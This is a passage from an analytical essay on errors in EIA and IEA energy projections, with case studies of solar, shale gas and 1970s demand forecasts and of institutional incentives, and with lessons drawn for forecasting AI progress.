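A small error in a total can also mislead, because large errors may have cancelled out. O'Neill and Desai studied the editions from 1982 to 2002 at horizons of up to 15 years. The EIA's forecasts of total energy consumption were off by about 2% on average at horizons of up to nine years, and by 3% to 4% at ten to thirteen years. From about five years onward, the forecasts tended to be too low.

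The analysis split each error into a mistake about the starting level, a mistake about the trend, and ordinary year-to-year variation that the model isn't meant to predict. Because of that variation, even a perfect trend projection would have missed by about 1%. The forecasts' tendency to be too low came almost entirely from mistakes about the trend.

Energy consumption equals GDP multiplied by energy intensity. At horizons beyond about twelve years, projected GDP was more than 15% too high and projected energy intensity was more than 15% too low. Errors of 15% in each would nearly cancel, leaving projected consumption only about 2% too low ($1.15 \times 0.85 \approx 0.98$). O'Neill and Desai point out that correcting just one of the two would have made the consumption projections worse.

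These long-range errors also run in the opposite direction to those Auffhammer found within the first two years, where forecasts of GDP were too low and forecasts of energy intensity were too high. A forecaster who wanted to avoid underestimating energy intensity would presumably not underestimate it by 15% in the long run. The comparison is imperfect because the longest horizons come mostly from 1980s editions, but it counts against a stable preference for erring in one direction.

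The same cancellation occurs between sectors. *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts* (Winebrake and Sakva, 2006) examined five-year projections made between 1982 and 1998. The average error for total consumption was 0.1%, which would normally suggest no bias. But the EIA had overestimated industrial consumption by 5.9% on average and underestimated transportation by 4.5%. Sakva's earlier thesis, *Evaluation of errors in national energy forecasts* (2005), found that forecasts of almost all the quantities it examined were consistently too high or consistently too low, with price errors as large as 250%.

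In *Understanding Errors in EIA Projections of Energy Demand*, Fischer, Herrnstadt and Morgenstern (2008) used 22 years of projections to try to separate errors in the EIA's model from errors in its inputs. After adjusting for errors in GDP, oil prices and the weather, they still found that the EIA underestimated total demand by an average of 2% a year at horizons of one to five years. This probably means 2% in each projected year, not a shortfall that compounded to about 10% by the fifth. For individual fuels and sectors, the errors ranged up to 7%. The most consistent biases were in renewables and natural gas for power plants, diesel-type fuels for transportation, and household electricity.

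Fischer and colleagues suspect hidden biases in the model. That is plausible, but what remains after their adjustment also includes the effect of any input they didn't adjust for, such as new laws or the price of coal. Their 2% doesn't necessarily conflict with Winebrake and Sakva's 0.1%. Errors in the inputs may have offset errors in the model, in which case correcting only the inputs would reveal the model's bias.

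This work found little sign of learning. O'Neill and Desai compared projections at horizons of three, five and seven years and saw no clear improvement over time, even after the EIA switched to NEMS. Winebrake and Sakva found none within any sector. The EIA did report a "marked improvement" in the average errors for prices and net imports in its older audit. Its average oil price error fell from 65.5% for the editions up to 2001 to 52.9% for those up to 2006. But the editions added after 2001 were so recent that their projections had had little time to diverge from actual prices.

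### The change of sign

When O'Neill and Desai wrote, they could reasonably say that the EIA tended to underestimate energy consumption, but anyone looking at the record today would conclude that it tended to overestimate it. The errors below are for the tenth year after each edition's first projected year. They come from the older audit for editions up to 1991 and from the EIA's 2022 audit for the rest.

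| Edition | Year projected | Error in total energy consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 1996 | −6.7% |
| 1989 | 1998 | −4.5% |
| 1991 | 2000 | −3.4% |
| 1994 | 2003 | +1.0% |
| 1998 | 2007 | +7.2% |
| 2001 | 2010 | +16.6% |
| 2005 | 2014 | +18.6% |
| 2010 | 2019 | +3.5% |

In the older audit, 52% of consumption projections from the editions made with NEMS were too high, which looks nearly unbiased, but sixteen years later the share was 81%.

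The 1995 edition is especially informative because its projection of the country's energy use was 4.3% too low for 2000 but 6.1% too high for 2010. The same people made both projections at the same time with the same model, so a change in their preferences can't explain the difference. The error changed sign because energy use grew by 13% between 1993 and 2000 and then stopped growing, while the EIA's projections kept rising.

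The sign also changes in short-term forecasts, where there is less time for new laws to matter. *Asymmetry and Interdependence when Evaluating U.S. Energy Information Administration Forecasts* (Garratt, Petrella and Zhang, 2022) studied quarterly forecasts of the world oil market from 1983 to 2019, up to six quarters ahead. Over the whole period, the EIA underestimated oil demand by 0.6% to 0.8% at most horizons and supply by slightly more, while its price forecasts had no significant bias.

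But the price result averages over periods with opposite biases. The EIA forecast prices that were too high until the late 1990s, too low in the decade before the 2008–2009 recession, and too high again after 2010. Its errors for demand and supply were mostly in the opposite direction.

Garratt and colleagues then allowed for asymmetric preferences and let the loss from an error in one quantity depend on the errors in the others, which is reasonable because the EIA bases its demand and supply forecasts on an expected oil price. With this more flexible loss function, they could no longer reject rationality. But the implied preferences about oil prices had to change from one period to another, and almost any forecast can look rational if we allow preferences to change whenever the errors do.

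Their comparison with a persistence forecast, which assumes that a quantity stays at its last observed value, adds to the doubt. The EIA's forecasts did better on squared error, though less so for oil prices. They were not significantly better under the loss function that makes them look rational. A forecaster who really had those preferences could have used the last observed value instead, so we would expect their forecasts to do at least somewhat better than that.

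A more natural explanation is assumption drag, a term O'Neill and Desai borrow from demographers to describe forecasters' slowness to accept new information. If growth speeds up, their forecasts will be too low for years, then too high if growth slows down. This fits the change in energy consumption after 2000 without appealing to preferences.

A sensible correction can come too late if the trend it captures is about to end. When the EIA introduced NEMS in 1994, it began to model coal mining productivity explicitly, which addressed one cause of its high coal price projections. Productivity stopped rising around 2000, but most NEMS editions did not project this, and the EIA's coal price projections became too low.

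### Shifting AI forecasts to correct for past misses

By late 2001, ten-year errors were available for the energy consumption projections in the 1985, 1986, 1989 and 1991 editions of the EIA's outlook. All four projections were too low, by 4.6% on average. The 2001 edition projected 113.6 quadrillion British thermal units for 2010. Scaling this up to correct for the past bias would have given 119.1, but the actual figure was 97.5. The correction would have increased the error from 17% to 22%.

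Past AI forecasts that put some capability too late are likewise a reason to move current ones earlier only if whatever caused the misses is still at work and forecasters haven't already allowed for it. Many forecasters have already moved their dates much earlier, as the Metaculus community has done for AGI since 2020. Someone who subtracts another ten years because the 2020 forecast looks too late may be correcting the same mistake twice.

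Counting each forecast separately will also exaggerate how strong the pattern is, because a hundred forecasts from the early 2020s that all missed the same acceleration are closer to one observation than to a hundred. If forecasters are mainly slow to recognize changes in the trend, their dates will be too late while progress speeds up and too early after it slows down. Anyone who moves every date earlier is then betting that progress will keep being faster than forecasters expect.

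A shift is easier to justify when there is a known reason for it. If a projection assumes no new regulation and a new law seems likely, a user can adjust for that without looking at past errors. A user can also adjust when a forecaster openly gives an early date because preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early. A company deciding how many people to hire may want the median instead, but it can't work that out from a single date, so forecasters should say which quantile they are reporting and preferably give several.

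## Case histories of solar power, shale gas and overestimated demand

The most useful forecasting errors to study are those whose causes researchers have investigated. Official projections of solar power and US shale gas were too low for years. In the 1970s, almost everyone who forecast total US energy use greatly overestimated it.

### Solar power

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, charted the IEA's solar projections against actual installations. By late 2017 he had used 13 editions of the WEO from the previous 16 years, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017) reported. Actual installations climb steeply, while each projection starts higher than the one before it and then stays roughly level. According to Hoekstra, every WEO since the first solar projection in 2002 had assumed that the industry "would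 hardly grow or even contract".

In early 2016 the IEA projected that the world would add just 50 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity a year, with additions declining from 2017, according to Business Insider India's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024). The central scenario of the IEA's 2018 outlook projected that annual additions would fall to 90 GW by 2035, as pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported. The world installed 605 GW in 2025, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). That is nearly seven times what the 2018 scenario projected for 2035.

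*A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes how this happened. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations but left the trend after that almost unchanged. In effect, it made a persistence forecast of yearly additions, assuming they would stay fixed even though a fixed addition is a shrinking percentage of a growing stock.

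Suppose the world has 100 units of solar capacity and adds 25 in the coming year. If it keeps adding 25 a year, capacity reaches $100 + 10 \times 25 = 350$ after ten years. If capacity instead keeps growing by 25% a year, it reaches $100 \times 1.25^{10} \approx 931$.

| Years ahead | Additions stay at 25 | Stock grows 25% a year | Percentage error | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 125 | 0% | 0 |
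| 5 | 225 | 305 | −26% | −0.30 |
| 10 | 350 | 931 | −62% | −0.98 |
| 20 | 600 | 8,674 | −93% | −2.67 |

The flat projection is exactly right in the first year and only 4% too low in the second, so a test at short horizons would barely reveal the mistake. After that, the log error grows faster than the horizon and more than triples between year five and year ten. It would only have doubled if the projection had been wrong about the growth rate by a constant amount. The growth-rate error instead increases every year, because an addition of 25 is 25% of the projected stock at the start but less than 8% by year ten.

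Updating the starting point doesn't fix this. Five years later the stock is 305 and the coming year's additions are 76. A forecaster who holds those additions flat will project 1,068 for ten years ahead, when the actual stock will be 2,842. The new projection is again 62% too low, even though it is much higher than the old one.

The broadest check, by Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland, covers every WEO from 1993 to 2022. They published it in *Renewable and Sustainable Energy Reviews* in 2025 and summarized it in pv magazine as *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development*. They found that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but its projections of solar were far too low. For most of those years, solar was such a small part of the total that even a huge error would barely have affected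 it. Even in the 2022 edition's Net Zero scenario, yearly solar additions peak at 657 GW in 2040. Actual additions were within 8% of that in 2025.

Lopez and colleagues aren't neutral. They explain in pv magazine that the world builds 63.4 terawatts (TW, or thousand GW) of solar in their university's own research, compared with 15.5 TW by 2050 in the Net Zero scenario. But their finding about past projections doesn't depend on that research, and it agrees with Hoekstra's.

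### Why the solar projections stayed flat

Expiring subsidies do not seem to explain the flat lines on Hoekstra's chart. Those lines come from what the IEA then called its New Policies Scenario, in which, by Koomey's account, governments renew support schemes that expire. In the IEA's Current Policies Scenario, the schemes end on their expiry dates, much as tax credits do in the EIA's Reference case. Renewal nearly doubled yearly additions by 2040 in the 2017 edition and raised them by about half in the 2018 edition, but additions still grew little over time. Expiry probably matters more in the American projections, though the EIA also attributes its underestimates to falling costs, better output from each unit of capacity and state requirements for renewable power.

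Costs are a bigger problem for the IEA. Koomey notes that each doubling of cumulative production has historically cut the cost of solar panels by 20% to 25%. The world had about 633 GW of solar in 2019, according to an IEA estimate quoted in Fortune (2020). Adding 100 GW a year for twenty years would multiply that by 4.2, or just over two doublings. If installed capacity approximates cumulative production, panels would then cost 37% to 45% less. It's hard to see why buyers would keep installing the same amount every year as panels became that much cheaper.

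Koomey inferred that the IEA treated policy as the main, and perhaps only, driver of solar growth. The flat line would then make some sense if governments ordered a fixed number of gigawatts each year, because unchanged policy would mean unchanged additions whatever the panels cost. But with a fixed subsidy per panel, falling costs attract more buyers, so additions grow even when policy stays the same.

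Koomey raised the possibility that the IEA's model also limits how fast solar can expand, to represent the difficulty of running a grid on a variable source. He and his colleagues had found three layers of such limits on wind power in the version of NEMS that the EIA used for its 1999 edition. The limits held wind back even when the researchers assumed high carbon taxes. Koomey found it odd that a limit would take effect at the start of every new IEA projection when nothing similar had slowed actual growth. Lopez and colleagues suspect that the IEA's model includes only large grid batteries and leaves out those in homes and electric cars, which could also store solar power.

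Much of the error comes from China. It installed 368 GW in 2025, about 61% of the world total, and accounted for roughly two thirds of the increase over 2024. Forecasting world solar therefore largely means forecasting Chinese policy and factories, which few outsiders could have predicted in 2010. But the rest of the world installed 237 GW, more than twice what the IEA had projected in 2018 for the whole world in 2035. So Chinese installations can't explain the whole error, though cheap Chinese panels also affected installations elsewhere.

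Some critics suspected political pressure from established energy companies, but according to Green Car Reports' *Soaring growth of solar power demonstrated in one chart*, Hoekstra did not.

A much cruder method did better than the IEA's. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated exponential growth when the world had only 7 to 15 GW of solar. Fortune calculated that this implied 448 GW in 2019 or 1,120 GW in 2020, depending on the base year. The IEA reported 633 GW for 2019 and forecast 770 GW for 2020. Against these figures, the extrapolations were 29% too low and 45% too high, which are small errors for a quantity that had grown at least fiftyfold. But one success is weak evidence for a method, because people tend to remember the extrapolations that worked.

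### The IEA's defense and its current projections

The IEA's defense is that it doesn't forecast, a point it repeats about the 2025 edition's scenarios in *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*. This is a fair answer to the part of the error that comes from new laws, but not to the rest, because solar panels get cheaper under existing laws too. *Hits and Misses*, an American Enterprise Institute article about the LUT study, accepts that scenarios aren't predictions but adds that they need some plausibility to be of practical use.

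The defense also doesn't cover the IEA's separate reports on renewables, which do contain forecasts. In 2020 the agency forecast that the world would add 1,092 GW of renewable capacity of all kinds from 2022 to 2026. It raised this to 1,496 GW in 2021 and to 1,920 GW in 2022, a 76% increase in two years (Gabbatiss, 2022, *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*). *'Exceptional new normal'* (Evans, 2021) reports that during those two years the agency raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% in six months.

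The IEA attributed the 2022 revision to high fossil fuel prices and policies that governments adopted after Russia invaded Ukraine. Nobody could have expected a forecaster in 2020 to foresee the invasion, but nearly half of the total increase (404 of 828 GW) came in the 2021 report, before it happened.

Even the final revision looks too small. Its total of 1,920 GW over five years averages 384 GW a year, but the world added about 800 GW of renewables in 2025 alone, according to IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). Solar additions in 2024 and 2025 together came to about 1,145 GW, more than the 2020 forecast had for all renewables over five years.

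The agency lowered its forecast in October 2025, citing an early end to US tax incentives and changes to Chinese electricity auctions. RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook as US policy shifts* reports a cut of 900 GW, from 5,500 to 4,600 GW of growth by 2030. The outlook probably changed much less. PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030* lists cuts for US solar and for China that total about 270 GW, and much of the remaining difference seems to exist because the older total counted growth from a year earlier.

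Projected solar additions are still nearly flat in the 2025 edition of the WEO. They average about 540 GW a year to 2035 in the Current Policies Scenario and reach about 650 GW in the Stated Policies Scenario, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The lower figure is below what the world installed in 2025, and the higher is only 7% above it. According to pv magazine, the IEA blames the stall under current policies mainly on the difficulty of integrating more solar into power systems.

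Headlines about these editions can hide how flat the projected yearly additions are. Evans and Viisainen (2024), in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*, reported that the 2024 edition had solar generation quadrupling by 2030. In the 2025 edition's Stated Policies Scenario, solar capacity more than quadruples by 2035. Both are fast growth in a sense, but installed capacity can quadruple without any increase in yearly additions.

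The main scenarios changed little in the 2026 edition, according to Evans, so the flat pattern has probably survived. The IEA's newest renewables report also fits this pattern. It forecasts 3.6 TW of new solar from 2026 to 2031, according to Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*. That is the same total the IEA forecast a year earlier for 2025 to 2030, as pv magazine reported. Over six years, it averages about 600 GW a year, almost exactly what the world installed in 2025.

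This time the flat projection could be right. Growth in additions slowed to 12% in 2025, and policy has become less favorable in the two countries that the IEA singled out. Solar additions can't grow forever, so a repeated forecast of a plateau will eventually be correct. But the IEA has predicted plateaus too early for two decades, so its timing deserves little trust. *Reality keeps surprising the IEA* (Hannam, 2026) describes a new book on the agency's underestimates. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2023* (2023) did name the pace of solar deployment as a key uncertainty, and exploring that uncertainty helps readers more than another flat projection does.

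### Shale gas

Shale gas is natural gas trapped in dense rock. Producers release it by drilling horizontally and fracturing the rock with high-pressure fluid. Starting around 2008, US producers drilled longer horizontal wells, improved fracturing techniques and recovered more of the gas. Costs fell, and output grew faster than the EIA had projected in nearly all of its cases. According to the agency's latest audit, output in some years exceeded even the High Oil and Gas Supply case, which was meant to represent faster progress.

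How the EIA builds its side cases helps explain how this could happen. In the 2026 edition, the high case has technology improving 50% faster than in the Reference case. As a hypothetical example, if output per well improves by 2% a year in the Reference case and 3% in the high case, the gains after ten years are 22% and 34%. If the true rate is 10% a year, output per well rises by 159%, and the high case is hardly more accurate than the Reference case. When forecasters create a range by scaling their central assumption up and down, the range will be too narrow if that assumption is badly wrong.

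Technology and rising demand both contributed. Coal plants closed faster than expected, power companies used more gas to balance wind and solar, and exports of liquefied gas grew rapidly. Some of this demand resulted from cheap gas itself, which displaced coal in power plants in the mid-2010s, so forecasters who misjudged drilling also misjudged coal. Similar techniques raised oil production from the early 2010s, and the repeal of restrictions on crude oil exports in late 2015 opened foreign markets.

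Shale gas was harder to forecast than solar. The IEA had years of data showing rapid solar growth but kept projecting that the growth would stop. Someone forecasting US gas production in 2005 had no comparable trend to extend, so Kurzweil's method would have missed the boom too. In both industries, companies install panels or drill wells in large numbers, one after another, so they can quickly apply what they learn from one to the next.

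### The demand forecasts of the 1970s

American forecasters made the opposite mistake with total energy use and overestimated it. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us*, added the actual figure for 2000 to a Department of Energy chart that summarized dozens of forecasts from the 1970s. The United States used about 103 exajoules (EJ) of energy that year, which was at the very bottom of the forecast range. One exajoule is a little less than a quadrillion British thermal units.

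The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo, by Dupree and West, was almost twice as high as actual demand. They assumed demand would grow 3.6% a year, about as fast as in the previous two decades. Dupree lowered the figure in 1975 to allow for higher prices and new policies. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson made a forecast with a statistical model of the economy. A 1963 study by Hans Landsberg and colleagues at the research institute Resources for the Future was more accurate than any of these.

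| Forecast | US energy use in 2000 | Percentage error | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsberg and colleagues, 1963 | 141 EJ | +37% | +0.31 |
| Dupree and West, before the embargo | 201 EJ | +95% | +0.67 |
| Dupree, 1975 | 172 EJ | +67% | +0.51 |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 EJ | +63% | +0.49 |

Dupree and West forecast about 28 years ahead, so a log error of 0.67 means they overestimated annual growth by about 2.4 percentage points. Their method was reasonable given the evidence they had. Energy use had risen in step with economic output for decades, and many forecasters assumed both would keep growing as before. Instead, economic growth slowed and energy use stopped rising in step with it.

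People used less energy as it became more expensive, but this usual explanation accounts for only part of the overestimated demand. Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil at roughly $25 a barrel and electricity at about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, both close to the actual prices in 2000, and still overestimated consumption by more than 60%. Later researchers found that models of this type give the right consumption for 2000 only if the user enters prices several times higher than the real ones. If energy use falls by about 3% for each 10% rise in price, for example, removing a 63% overestimate would take a fivefold price increase.

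The models did not allow for high prices to change the technology itself. Modelers had estimated people's response to prices from past data and assumed that the structure of the economy would stay the same. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, engineers and governments made efficiency a goal. A 1973 summer study by the American Physical Society had already shown that equipment used far more energy than physical laws required. Analysts in California then worked out how much could be saved at reasonable cost, and their results went into efficiency standards, first in the state and later nationally. These changes lasted, and by the time oil was cheap again, the economy needed much less energy for each dollar of output.

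California's energy commission also noticed that by the late 1970s nearly every household in the Sacramento valley had air conditioning, so demand from new buyers would soon run out. People extrapolating trends had overlooked this. The commission correctly expected growth in electricity use to slow, and counting appliances gave it a better forecast than extending the curve would have.

Craig and colleagues point out that forecasts can also be self-defeating. If a government adopts efficiency standards because of a prediction of runaway demand, the prediction will turn out too high even though it did some good. Nobody knows how much of the 1970s error arose this way.

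The 1963 study shows the risk of judging forecasts too early. Landsberg's team predicted energy use in 1980 almost exactly, because its projected growth was too slow for the 1960s and too fast for the years after the embargo, and the two errors cancelled out. But the forecast's errors grew over the twenty years after 1980.

The main exception to the pattern was Amory Lovins, an advocate of energy efficiency and renewables. In the 1970s he published a "soft path" scenario that matched US energy use at the end of the century almost exactly. He meant to show that low energy use was feasible and desirable, not that it was the most likely outcome. He was also wrong about much of the detail. Energy use was falling in his scenario by the 1990s, while actual use rose from 87 EJ in 1990 to 103 EJ in 2000. He had renewables supplying about a quarter of the total and nuclear power nothing, but renewables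 supplied only 7% and nuclear plants were still running. (The shares that Craig and colleagues list don't add up to 100%, so they are only a rough guide.)

Experts at the time did little to identify the accurate scenario. In a survey of nearly 200 experts, those who favored economic growth and nuclear power gave Lovins's work an E for quality, the lowest possible grade, while those more concerned about the environment gave it an A−. Craig and colleagues conclude that the experts' grades largely followed their own views on energy policy.

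### Electricity for computers

Around 2000, forecasters repeated part of this mistake with computers. In a 1999 *Forbes* article, Peter Huber and Mark Mills estimated that the internet used about 8% of US electricity and suggested that half of the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found the 8% estimate about eight times too high. The lab's announcement *What Can History Teach Us About Energy Forecasts* (2002) describes a later paper by Koomey and others on how analysts and the media had unwittingly spread inaccurate figures on electricity use and other energy questions.

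The forecast started from an eightfold overestimate of current electricity use, a log error of about 2.1, so even a correct growth rate would have left it eight times too high. The growth rate was also wrong, because computing became more efficient. Eric Masanet, Koomey and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the computing work done in the world's data centers had grown more than sixfold from 2010 to 2018, while their electricity use had risen by only about 6%.

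Official outlooks again project rapid growth in electricity demand. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the IEA projected that data centers worldwide would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 415 in 2024. Its cases for 2035 ranged from about 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours. The EIA's 2026 edition also projects strong growth for American data centers. Some of the growth has already happened. According to TaiyangNews, the IEA lists data centers among the causes of a rise of about 3% in world electricity demand in 2025.

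The internet episode is not enough to show that these figures are inflated. If the number of AI servers keeps growing exponentially after 2040, when that growth ends in the EIA's Reference case, the projection could turn out too low, as the solar projections did. If the efficiency of chips and software improves faster than the agency assumes, it could be too high, as in the 1970s. The two errors might also cancel, as the EIA's errors in GDP and energy intensity once did.

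### Where AI resembles each case

Forecasts were too low when producers could make or drill many small units, improve with each round and sell more as costs fell. They were too high when forecasters tied demand for an input to the size of the economy and its buyers found ways to use less. A new technology doesn't necessarily follow the first pattern. In 1962 US officials expected the cost of nuclear power to fall too, and they were wrong.

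AI capability looks more like solar and shale. Developers release new models often, apply what they learned from the last one, and have been increasing training compute several-fold a year. Forecasters can easily make the flat-additions mistake. If a system's task length doubles from half an hour to one hour in a year, someone who expects another half hour every year will forecast six hours after ten more years, while continued yearly doubling would give 1,024 hours. The shale record also suggests that a "fast progress" scenario may still be too slow if a forecaster builds it by making a slow central estimate somewhat faster.

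Solar is an imperfect guide to AI. It spread largely because panels became cheap, while much of the growth in training compute has come from companies spending more on each model. That spending can't outgrow revenue and investors' patience indefinitely, so limited funding could slow gains in AI capability, a constraint that falling panel prices did not place on solar.

Forecasts of AI adoption and its effects could err in either direction. A person can start using a cheap AI tool in minutes without waiting for a permit or a power line, so the number of users could outrun forecasts as solar did. Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and productivity often start from what the systems can do and assume that the economy will follow at a fixed rate, much as forecasters before 1973 assumed that energy use would follow economic output. But businesses may reorganize slowly, customers may want only so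 much of a service, and governments may respond to the forecasts themselves. Those are reasons to expect overestimates, at least in the early years. There is also reason to expect overestimates of demand for electricity and computing power if a forecaster holds the amount per task fixed, because every company that pays for them has an incentive to use less.

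## Institutional incentives in energy agencies and in AI forecasting

Some errors in energy projections come from the institutions that make them. Agencies must follow rules about what to assume, and governments and industries have a stake in the results. The evidence for these influences is uneven. Anyone can read the EIA's published assumptions, but an anonymous official's account of political pressure is hard to check, and claims about motives are often guesses.

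### The current-law rule

The EIA's own rules are the best-documented influence on its projections. The agency assumes that current laws will stay the same and that tax credits will expire, and it takes GDP growth and oil prices from outside the model.

A neutral agency has good reasons to base its projections on current law. If the EIA assumed that Congress would extend a tax credit, it would be predicting a vote, and opponents of the credit could accuse it of taking sides. Anyone can look up the laws in force on a given date. The rule also makes the projection more useful for comparing policies, though worse as a forecast.

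A single number can't serve as both a forecast and a baseline for measuring a policy's effect. For example, suppose a solar tax credit is about to expire and Congress has an 80% chance of extending it. Solar output in ten years will be 100 units with the credit and 60 without it. The best forecast, meaning the average outcome, is $0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 60 = 92$. Even with a perfect model, the Reference case would show 60, which is about 35% lower. But a member of Congress who wants to know how much the extension would add needs the 60, because the effect is the difference between 100 and 60, or 40 units. Measured against a baseline of 92, the extension would seem to add only 8.

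The resulting bias is large for some quantities. New laws tend to reduce energy intensity, so a projection that excludes them will usually be too high. In the 2022 audit, the EIA found that 96.2% of its energy intensity projections were too high, with an average error of 11.7%. The rule isn't the only cause, because later revisions to GDP also make old intensity projections look too high. But the EIA accepts that where policy or technology costs change radically, its projections "will tend to have statistical biases as a feature of the case design".

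That warning covers the main side cases as well as the Reference case. The high and low oil price cases assume the same laws, so if a new law cuts oil use, the whole range may be too high.

The EIA says its audits help it find unintended biases, but its error tables don't separate these from the biases the rule creates. An analyst could separate the two by rerunning an old edition with the laws that Congress later passed, much as Fischer and colleagues adjusted for GDP, oil prices and the weather. Without such a test, it is too easy to blame the rule for errors that came from the model.

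The direction of the bias also depends on politics. While Congress kept extending the wind and solar credits, the rule made projections of both too low. In 2025, however, Congress voted to end tax incentives early. Earlier editions had assumed the incentives would last until their legal expiry dates, which biases their projections upward.

Buying the GDP projection can be defended on similar grounds, because it protects the EIA from the suspicion that it adjusts its growth assumptions to suit the administration's budget. Buying the projection doesn't inherently bias it upward or downward, but the EIA inherits any mistake the vendor makes, including those the vendor shares with other economic forecasters. The EIA has more room for judgment on oil prices because it chooses the price path itself, and its paths have been too high for long periods and too low for others.

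### Assumption drag

Forecasters can also keep an outdated assumption that no rule requires. The political scientist William Ascher called this "assumption drag" in his 1978 book *Forecasting*. He compared past American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transportation and technology, and found that a forecast's core assumptions usually mattered more to its accuracy than the sophistication of its method. Forecasters often kept using those assumptions after newer data had contradicted them.

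Large institutions are probably more prone to this than individuals, even when nobody intends to mislead. Re-estimating a big model takes time, and energy specialists may not follow research on population or productivity closely enough to notice that an input is out of date. An agency also has to explain any sudden change from last year's edition.

Assumption drag is easier to test for than a motive, because an auditor can compare each assumption with the data available when the forecast was published. The forecaster was using an outdated assumption if the data had already changed by then, and was surprised like everyone else if they changed later. The AEO of April 2026 is a small example, since its oil price was already out of date on publication. The IEA's repeated projections of flat solar additions are a much larger one.

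To outsiders, the effect of the current-law rule can look like assumption drag. An agency can fix assumption drag by updating its inputs more often, but that wouldn't remove the bias from the current-law rule, because even a new projection leaves out laws that Congress will pass later.

### Forecasts made to win support

Some official projections were meant to persuade. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission, the US agency that then promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a forecast of electricity demand to the year 2000. The forecast assumed that electricity use would keep growing at its historical rate, and it used optimistic nuclear costs and a growing nuclear share of the market, which the forecasters chose by judgment. According to Craig and colleagues, the commission designed the forecast to sell nuclear power plants.

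The optimism led power companies to subsidize early orders for nuclear plants, often with government help such as a legal limit on their liability for accidents. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth in electricity use fell to a few percent a year. Plant costs did not fall as predicted, and new orders had stopped by the 1980s.

The commission's conflict of interest is documented, but that doesn't mean it caused the error. Extrapolating past growth was the normal method at the time, and people without a mandate to promote nuclear power also overestimated energy demand. In the 1960s the engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that the share of US energy used to generate electricity would keep growing by 2.6% a year, which implied 50% by 2000, but the actual share was 33%. Extended at the same rate, his projection would have passed 100% around 2027. An advocate who uses the standard method may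 have chosen it because it gave a convenient answer, or may have made the same mistake as everyone else.

President Nixon's Project Independence is a clearer case. Within a month of the 1973 oil embargo, Nixon, under pressure from the Watergate scandal, announced a plan to end US oil imports by 1980. A chart showed the country reaching self-sufficiency through conservation and higher production. Craig and colleagues write that the chart had "little or no analytical basis" and was a sketch to support a policy goal. Some energy experts predicted almost immediately that the plan would fail, and imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973.

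The chart and its failure are well documented, but the claim about how officials made the chart has weaker support. It rests partly on the personal contacts of one of the three researchers, who worked in Washington at the time and wrote almost thirty years later. The claim is still more credible than an anonymous allegation because a named researcher published it.

Honest forecasts can serve political ends too. Craig and colleagues note that advocates quote studies selectively and that officials sometimes use them to justify decisions they have already made. A government may also commission a study to delay a difficult choice or to lower an overambitious target to an achievable level. An audit of the numbers wouldn't find this kind of bias, because it is in how people use the forecast.

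### Pressure on the IEA

In November 2009 the *Guardian* reported a claim by an unnamed senior IEA official that the United States had encouraged the agency to play down how fast output from existing oil fields was declining and to exaggerate the chances of finding new reserves. The supposed aim was to avoid panic buying. The official disputed the IEA's projection that world oil supply would reach about 105 million barrels a day by 2030, and said that many inside the agency doubted supply could stay at even 90 to 95 million.

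The IEA denied the allegation, and its published work partly supports the denial. The 2008 WEO had examined decline rates at hundreds of oil fields and lowered its projection for 2030 by about 10 million barrels a day. An agency determined to hide a shortage would probably not have made that cut, though the IEA could still have cut less than its staff wanted.

This is weak evidence of political interference. The official was anonymous, and the *Guardian* did not publish a document showing that anyone had changed a number at Washington's request. The predicted shortage also didn't happen. World supply passed 100 million barrels a day within about ten years, helped by American shale oil. The official could still have been right about the pressure, but if American pressure did raise the projection, it made the projection more accurate.

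In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, publicly objected to the IEA's projection that oil demand would soon peak and said that the United States would leave the agency if it did not reform. Critics outside government, such as the NCEA, similarly argued that the IEA's main scenarios relied on climate policies that might never take effect. In November the IEA brought back the Current Policies Scenario, which it had left out for several years. Oil demand in that scenario keeps growing to 2050.

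Wright's statements are firm evidence that the US government applied pressure. The claim that this pressure brought the scenario back is an inference from the timing. The IEA, which insists that none of its scenarios is a forecast, also had a good analytical reason to restore this one. The United States and other governments were weakening energy policies, and readers could reasonably ask what would happen if planned measures never became law. The pressure and the analytical reason may both have contributed to the decision.

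The 2026 edition suggests that any influence had limits. The IEA kept the Current Policies Scenario, but also kept the Net Zero scenario and made few changes to the main scenarios. Adding a scenario is a fairly harmless response to pressure as long as the agency keeps the others and makes its assumptions public. It would be more worrying if an agency changed the assumptions within a scenario without explaining why.

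Critics have accused the IEA of favoring fossil fuels because its solar projections were too low and of favoring climate policy because its oil projections were too low. Both could be right, since the agency could be biased against solar in one part of its model and against oil in another. Criticism from both sides therefore doesn't prove that the agency is neutral, and the only way to find out whether it is biased is to check each projection.

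### Who gains from an AI forecast

AI forecasters have no equivalent of the EIA, with its published rules and legal independence. Many of the people who know most about AI work for companies that sell it, and some of the others depend on those companies for access.

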